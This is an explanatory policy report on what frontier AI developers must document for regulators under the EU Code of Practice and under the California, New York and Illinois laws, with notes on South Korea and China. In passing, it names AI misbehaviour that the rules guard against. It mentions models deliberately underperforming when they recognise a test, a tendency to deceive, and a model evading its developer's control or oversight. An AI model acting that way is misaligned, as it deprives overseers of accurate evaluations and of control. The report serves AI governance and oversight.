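Supporters of the Code can reply that a company has to justify its criteria to the AI Office in an unredacted document. There is also a good case for letting companies draft the criteria first, because they know their models best, the science of measuring these risks is young, and a figure fixed in law can soon be out of date, as the 10^25 threshold shows.

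The reply depends on the Office's willingness to reject weak justifications. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which its glossary, as METR quotes it, defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Because it can compare the unredacted frameworks of all signatories, the Office can ask why other companies' limits for biological risk are looser if one company sets a strict and workable one.

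Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider moving ahead with more capable models because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If companies relied on them routinely, the least careful developer would set the level of risk that the others accept.

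## What must the report on a single model contain?

Commitment 7 of the Code requires a company to write a Model Report, which applies the company's framework to one model and explains to the AI Office why the company considers that model safe enough to release. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* list what the report must contain. A company can refer to information it has already sent the Office instead of repeating it. It can also cover several models in one report if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others.

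### What the model is and how it should behave

Measure 7.1 first requires a general description of the model's architecture, training method and data. The company must also describe the model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as use certain tools). The company must explain how the model differs in these respects from its other models on the market, which helps the AI Office judge whether the tests of those models are still a good guide to this one.

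The report must also describe how the company and others have used the model and are likely to use it, including to build, supervise or test other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not state explicitly whether its risk duties cover a company's internal use, whereas the Code's definition of "use" includes it. An official might learn from this description that the model had graded its successor's safety tests, in which case a flaw in the first model could hide a flaw in the second.

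The company lists the versions of the model and describes how their risks and safeguards differ. It may have a public version with filters, another with fewer filters for vetted biologists, and an internal one with none. The Office can then check that the test results come from the versions people will use.

The last item is the model specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. It includes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. If the specification requires the model to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious, but the test records show that it answers them, the Office knows a safeguard has failed.

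### Why the company thinks release is acceptable

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The AI Office can compare this justification with the criteria in the provider's framework. It would have reason to question a justification that relies on a criterion missing from the framework, or on a smaller safety margin than the framework specifies.

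The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that argues its model is safe because nobody has found a reliable way around the filters must name the discovery of one. The Office can then watch for these conditions after release, and the company cannot easily claim later that they are irrelevant.

Finally, the company describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether governments, external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision. The Code does not specify how detailed this description must be. "The safety committee reviewed the results and approved the release" might be enough, although the Office would not learn from it whether anyone on the committee objected.

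### Risks, tests and safeguards

Measure 7.3 takes up most of the report. The company explains how it looked for risks, how each one could lead to harm, and what it assumed about the model's users. It then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose full capabilities have been drawn out, for instance with better prompts, extra tools or further training. If the gap between the two estimates is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so the Office should examine those most closely.

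The company has to report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring and how testers elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human scores where it can. Testers must work at least as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming because it recognises a test. An official can use these details to judge whether a low score reflects limited ability or inadequate testing.

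For each relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The company adds any other records that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Five samples can expose a badly broken test but will usually miss a rare fault. If the scoring software gets one answer in five wrong, five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one mistake. If it gets one answer in fifty wrong, the chance falls to about 10%, and an official would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

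The report also describes the access and resources that testers had. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, so the Office has reason to doubt a reassuring score from a team that had four days.

The company then describes every safety measure, explains why it should withstand attempts to bypass it, and states its limitations. For security, the company states which attackers it wants to keep out and how its measures do this. If it replaced a measure on the Code's list with another, it explains why. The Code requires no security measures for a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

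Finally, the measure requires a general description of how, over the next six months, the company plans to develop the model further, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add. The AI Office can use this to prepare its own tests and to see whether safeguards are keeping pace with capabilities. The company does not break the Code if its plans change.

Comparing companies will be harder than checking a single one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats for biological tests, and that they pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users access to models on different terms. One of its nine recommendations is a standard format for reporting uplift, the extra success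 that people have with a model's help.

The Office could also run the same tests on every model. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. The Office could then compare companies' own figures with the results of these common tests.

### Outside reports and when external evaluators are required

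Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from the external evaluators who tested the model and from outside security reviewers. Existing confidentiality agreements still apply, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The company must explain why it chose the evaluators, but it doesn't have to endorse their reports. The AI Office can use the reports to check whether people with less at stake in the release reached the same conclusions as the company.

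Appendix 3.5 requires the company to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. This does not apply if the model is no riskier than a suitable older model, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days.

If no external evaluator took part, the report must explain which exception applied and how the company met the conditions for it. A company that failed to find an evaluator must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A hurried release schedule is not an exception. If a model is due for release on 1 March 2027 and evaluators need 20 business days to finish on 19 February, they would have to start on 25 January, so a public call for evaluators would have to open in December at the latest.

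The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

Independence is harder to define. The Code rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, yet an evaluator may earn much of its income from the companies whose models it tests. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to help develop requirements for evaluators, and called these requirements critical to the credibility of external testing. In July the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI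 models*, published in October, the Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the Office's views may still change. Until the Office decides, companies have to judge for themselves how much paid work makes an evaluator dependent.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must share the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, if these are available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the company's rules for responsible disclosure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Signatories need not provide this access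 for models that qualify for the low-risk exception.

### Changes to the wider risk landscape

Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that matter beyond the model. The Code's examples include a new way to improve capabilities, an architecture that needs much less computing power, chains of thought that humans can no longer read easily, and better methods of training a model across computers in different places.

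The AI Office could learn from such news that its rules are going out of date. If one company can build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, others may soon build one below the 10^25 threshold. Such a discovery may also be among the company's most valuable secrets, so this could be the item that companies are most reluctant to write down in full.

### One finding, from test to release

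In the framework example, the company's model scored 54% on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, above the company's limit of 50%. Suppose the company now pays for a study of novices in a real laboratory. METR's template would accept this kind of study as better evidence than the benchmark score.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at cell culture (68.8%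 against 55.3%), though this difference could also be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Tests on a computer can give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A company that reported just one kind of study could make its model look harmless or alarming, which is a good reason for the Code to require all relevant results. Today's models are also far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the laboratory trial is weak evidence of how much a new model would help.

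In the company's hypothetical study, 200 novices attempt harmless tasks, half using a version of the model without safeguards. With the model, 70 of 100 succeed at cell culture, compared with 50 of 100 without it. That makes success 1.4 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.8), so the help is measurable. Nine people complete the whole sequence with the model and six without it. That ratio is 1.5 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.1), so the model may give no help with the full sequence or may make success four times as likely. The study does not show that the model is harmless, and the company keeps it in the biological tier.

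To estimate the risk, the company assumes that 100 of every 100,000 serious attempts by novices to make a biological weapon would succeed without AI. Its framework allows a model to add at most 50 successes to that figure. As a safety margin, the company assumes that the model makes success four times as likely, which is close to the top of the interval. In its tests, attackers get past the safeguards 5% of the time but find no single method that always works.

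| Situation | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards, best estimate (1.5 times) | 150 | 50 |
| Model without safeguards, cautious estimate (4 times) | 400 | 300 |
| Cautious estimate, safeguards fail 5% of the time | 115 | 15 |
| Cautious estimate, safeguards fail 10% of the time | 130 | 30 |

The cautious estimate is six times the limit without safeguards, but the model stays within the limit with them, even if they fail twice as often as in testing. The company decides to release the model through an API and keep the weights private. Under Measure 7.2, it writes that its justification would no longer hold if attackers got past the safeguards more than one time in six, because the model would then add more than 50 successes.

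The result in this report depends heavily on the choice of estimate. With the best estimate of 1.5, the company could have released the model with no safeguards and stayed exactly at its limit. The figure of 100 successes without AI is even less certain, because nobody can measure it. If the true figure were 1,000, the same calculation would add 150 successes even with the safeguards working as tested, three times the limit. If the company had given its estimates in words, as the Code allows, an official would have a harder time finding the weak assumption.

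### When the documents are due

Suppose the company puts this model on the market on Monday 1 March 2027. Its dates under the Code are:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Monday 15 February 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework, two weeks before release |
| Monday 22 February | AI Office gets the framework, if the company confirmed it on the last day |
| Monday 1 March | AI Office gets the Model Report |
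| Monday 22 March | Last day for the full report if the company uses the 15-business-day delay |
| Wednesday 1 September | AI Office gets an updated Model Report |

A document is "confirmed" when it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The company does not need the AI Office's approval for the framework, the Model Report or the release, and the Office will often read the report after people have started using the model.

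Samwald and colleagues set a second deadline, which requires the company to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has reached or will reach the systemic-risk threshold. If the company sent that notice on 4 January, it would have to confirm its framework by 1 February, two weeks earlier than the release date alone would require. The four-week limit applies even if the company later postpones the release. It matters most for a company's first model with systemic risk, because the company will usually already have a framework for later ones.

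The company can send the full Model Report up to three weeks late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the test results and samples. The Office may therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence until the full report arrives. The company can delay updates on the same terms. It may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where national security laws require this.

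The six-month update is due only for models that are among the company's most capable on the market. Even then, the company can skip it in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is no riskier than a suitable older model for every risk that the company has identified.

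### What forces an early update

A company must update the report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. In the biology example, the company would have to update the report if attackers started getting past the safeguards a quarter of the time, because it had named that condition itself.

A model can also become more capable after release, through further training, new tools or more computing time for each answer. People may start using it in new ways, such as connecting it to laboratory robots. A serious incident, a near miss or progress in testing can undermine the case too. If researchers show that a benchmark misses much of what models can do in a laboratory, a company that relied on it has to reassess its case, even though its model hasn't changed.

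When the company changes a model already on the market, it must finish a new full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. For other events, the Code requires only that the report be updated within "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Each update includes a changelog, as updates to the framework do.

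### The "similarly safe or safer" shortcut

Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of a model they have already assessed. The Code lets them do less work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for less work on biological weapons but not on cyber offence.

The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without meeting either condition. In both cases, the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

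The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model's scores on quick benchmarks, both for general ability and for the risk in question, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. And the company must not know of any difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The company leaves a margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

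If the company released a smaller version of its March model in May 2027, it would still have to file a Model Report and justify the comparison with the March model in it. It would not need external evaluators for the risks that qualify, and if all the risks qualified, it could skip the six-month updates. The Code also waives the published summary for such models. If the March model later lost its status as a safe reference, for instance because users found a way around its safeguards, the company would have six months to find another reference or do all the work it had skipped.

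The shortcut is much less useful to newcomers. A company can assume it knows its own models well enough, but for another company's model it needs the weights and everything else a full assessment would require. A small developer might have a model much weaker than Claude Opus 4 and still be unable to use Opus 4 as its reference. Even a competitor's open-weight model may not qualify, because the download does not include all the information an assessor needs.

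### Relief for small companies

The Code's drafters assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. At the current threshold, many more might have to write Model Reports, including some with few staff.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports to the extent their size and capacity make this necessary, but the deadlines remain the same. These companies can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, and the Office may offer support or resources. The allowance for less detail depends on the company's size and not on how dangerous the model is, so the Office would have good reason to object to a report with little detail from a small company with a very capable model.

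### Records kept for the AI Office

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a file that is more detailed than the Model Report, and the AI Office can request this file. It describes the model's architecture, how the model fits into AI systems (as far as the company knows), the testing strategies and results, and the safety measures. The company must keep the file up to date and retain it for at least ten years after release, so until at least March 2037 in the example. Under the Code's transparency chapter, signatories meet the extra documentation duties in the second section of Annex XI by keeping this file.

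Signatories must also keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions in managing risk. If they rely on a particular method to show that they follow the Code, they must keep track of their reasons for choosing it. They do not have to store this information in one place and can compile it when the Office asks.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office lacks crucial evidence because companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to make them visible without prescribing how companies decide.

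Her claim is slightly too strong for signatories. The Model Report must explain the decision to release, and the Office can ask for records of other key decisions. But the Code does not define "key", and a company may not think of stopping its tests on a particular day as a decision. A standard list of key decisions would help officials ask for the right records and help companies know what to write down at the time.

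Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties under Article 55.

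## What documents do US states and other countries require?

In the EU, a company sends its detailed report on a model to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. California relies mainly on publication. The largest developers must put their safety framework on their website, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's wording.

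### Which companies California covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's SB 53 counts all the computing that went into a model towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

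This leaves some doubt about companies that adapt somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23 of its own. The resulting model is above the threshold. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the start-up used less than a thousandth of the total. The start-up is probably exempt, since the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but California has no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third rule to settle the matter.

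A compute threshold can also miss capable models that took less computing to train. The legislature partly recognized this problem, noting in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself.

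### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's documents have to address "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

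- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

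California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU's list of systemic risks. It omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, and it includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step and did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the attack would apparently fall outside California's definition, although the Code's category of cyber offence would cover it. Since people have directed most cyberattacks so far, a company could leave much of the cyber risk out of its California documents.

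### The published framework, item by item

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, possibly in several tiers, and assessing whether a model has reached them
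3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the safeguards work
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering, whether by outsiders or its own staff
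8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that people follow these processes
10. managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The Code covers most of the same topics but requires more specific answers. California does not require a company to define a risk tier above its current models, forecast when it will reach that tier, or set criteria for when a risk is acceptable. A company could also meet California's requirement to describe its approach to third parties by writing that it consults outside experts when it thinks they would be useful.

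The words "comply with" give the framework legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If the framework says the company "will" test every model for biological risk before deployment, the company must run the test, but if it says "may", skipping the test is no violation. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "may" to "will". OpenAI's framework uses "may" for its lighter tests, though not necessarily for this reason.

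Companies must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification. If the company in the earlier biological example raised its benchmark limit from 50% to 60% on 1 March 2027, it could wait until 31 March to tell the public, but the AI Office would receive the change within five business days of its confirmation.

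Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a company can have a model tested before the report is due.

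The basic report contains only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this could appear on an ordinary product page, and none of it concerns dangerous capabilities.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
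- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its framework for this model.

The company can put all of this in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards may have little new to write. The statute encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them.

California's law also leaves "summary" undefined. In its California summary, the company in the biological example might write that a study found the model measurably helped novices with one laboratory task, that the model had reached the company's biological threshold, and that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A reader would learn the conclusion, but not that it depends on an assumption about how many attempts at a weapon would succeed without AI. The company would have to give the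 AI Office its assumptions and detailed results in the Model Report.

California's law is stricter about timing because it has no equivalent of the Code's 15-business-day delay. If the company releases the model on 1 March, it must publish the summary of the results that day in California, while under the Code the AI Office might not get the underlying results until 22 March.

### The EU and California side by side

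The EU column gives the dates and recipients for signatories of the Code of Practice.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations, at any level of revenue | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); the main risk duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| When the safety framework is due | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Since 1 January 2026; material changes within 30 days |
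| Who gets the full framework | AI Office, without redactions | No authority automatically |
| When the report on one model is due | At release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | Before or at deployment |
| Who gets the full report on one model | AI Office; redactions only where national security law requires them | No authority automatically |
| What the public gets | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The framework and the transparency report, apart from permitted redactions |

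The EU requires a detailed report for a regulator, while California requires a shorter one that anyone can read. California's approach does not depend on a specialised office, because journalists can compare a company's promises with its conduct, researchers can compare thresholds across companies, and employees who know that a published statement is false can report it. But the public document must leave out details that would help attackers, including some of the evidence for its conclusions.

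In the EU, the AI Office can get that evidence, but the benefit depends on whether the Office has the staff and expertise to find mistakes, and the public has to trust that it does. A company that sells in both places has to satisfy both systems. This is probably better than either system alone, as long as the company's two accounts agree.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She signed on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27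 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced almost all of New York's original bill. The June 2025 version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The final act contains neither rule, and its provisions on access to the full text are less like the EU's than the original bill's were.

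The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, defines catastrophic risk the same way, and requires the same ten subjects in the framework and the same contents in the transparency report. But California requires a description of how the company "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York regulator could cite that wording when objecting to a vague framework.

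Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) likewise finds that the law closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways. The largest addition is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will administer the act and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, enforce some of its provisions alongside the attorney general.

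Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay a share of its costs. A company needs a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contact people. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material facts change. A company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

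New York's act requires a form of registration, but it gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model looks unsafe. The main benefit may be the list of registered developers that the office must publish, which shows outsiders which companies consider themselves covered. This can be hard to tell in California, because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use.

The office can also write rules, and the act lets it consider further reporting and publication duties, including a duty to send it frontier AI frameworks. If the office required unredacted copies, New York would move towards the EU's model without another vote in the legislature. Companies would probably contest such a rule, because the clause on sending frameworks does not mention redactions.

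*An Act to amend the general business law*, a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 but not yet enacted, would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The bill is separate from the March amendments and would address the main weakness of the existing laws, which is that a company can comply fully with a framework that requires very little.

The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Unlike California's law, it has no section protecting employees who report dangers. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law.

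### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require annual independent audits.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when whistleblower protections begin and large developers must file disclosure statements. The framework and the audit become mandatory on 1 January 2028.

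The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for the transparency report, which suggests that it is due from January 2027. But in the report, large developers have to summarise risk assessments made under their framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. This gap should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework for California.

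The Illinois act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects that California requires a framework to cover, and the contents of California's transparency report. It adopts New York's disclosure statement but requires companies to renew it every year. One agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, administers the law.

Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers collect several companies' reports automatically, but it won't make the results comparable, because the act does not prescribe common tests, units or headings.

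Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent private firm that the company hires and pays. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, but the state cannot. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the same redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

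| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| State body in charge of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Framework and transparency report | Published | Published, with the framework "in detail" | Published, with machine-readable summaries |
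| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., also compares the three laws in its October 2026 report *Regulating the Frontier*. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the states coordinated the laws, which their shared wording makes plausible.

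Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' laws a de facto national compliance standard, because developers offer their models nationwide, including in these states. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US market for AI. Large developers are unlikely to give up that share of the market to avoid writing a framework. A company can publish one framework for all three states if it follows the strictest wording, but it still has to track separate filings and deadlines.

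More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

### Where federal preemption stands

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress has not passed a law preempting the three state acts, which still stood in early December 2026.

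On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband funding. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. This standard is the order's most direct threat to the state documentation requirements described here.

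An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The states evidently did not treat the order as binding, since New York finished its law and Illinois passed one in the seven months after it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preempting state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. A president acting alone cannot, but an agency's rules can override state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary authority. The FCC regulates communications, and it is doubtful that its powers extend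 to how an AI developer documents biological risks.

Congress could settle the question and has several drafts to choose from. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on certain state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to the draft text quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

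California's framework would probably fall under that ban. The transparency report is a harder case because companies must provide it when they deploy a model, so a state could argue that the requirement regulates deployment, not development. The public might lose less information if the federal disclosures were as detailed as California's. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

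*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also let the federal government block unsafe models, which none of the three states can do. Supporters of strict regulation might therefore accept preemption as part of this bill even if they would reject it on its own.

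These drafts compete with the dozens of AI bills that Bullis (2026) counted in the House and Senate in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard could now follow.

The state laws already allow for federal rules. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident reporting rules. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its entire act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Federal preemption would not affect the same companies' obligations to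 the EU's AI Office.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training passes a compute threshold. The enforcement decree sets this threshold at 10^26 operations and adds criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

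Korea uses the same compute threshold as California, but its rules on who receives the documentation are closer to the EU's. Article 32 requires a submission to the government but does not require a public version, and it specifies the contents in much less detail than the Code does.

Article 34 separately requires operators of "high-impact" AI to prepare and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. Companies use high-impact AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. The requirement depends on how people use a system and not on how much computing went into it, so it can cover a small model that screens job applicants.

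### China

China requires providers of many generative AI services to carry out a security assessment before releasing them to the public. The requirement is in Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, and applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also file their algorithm with the authorities. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing, but the assessments are not public.

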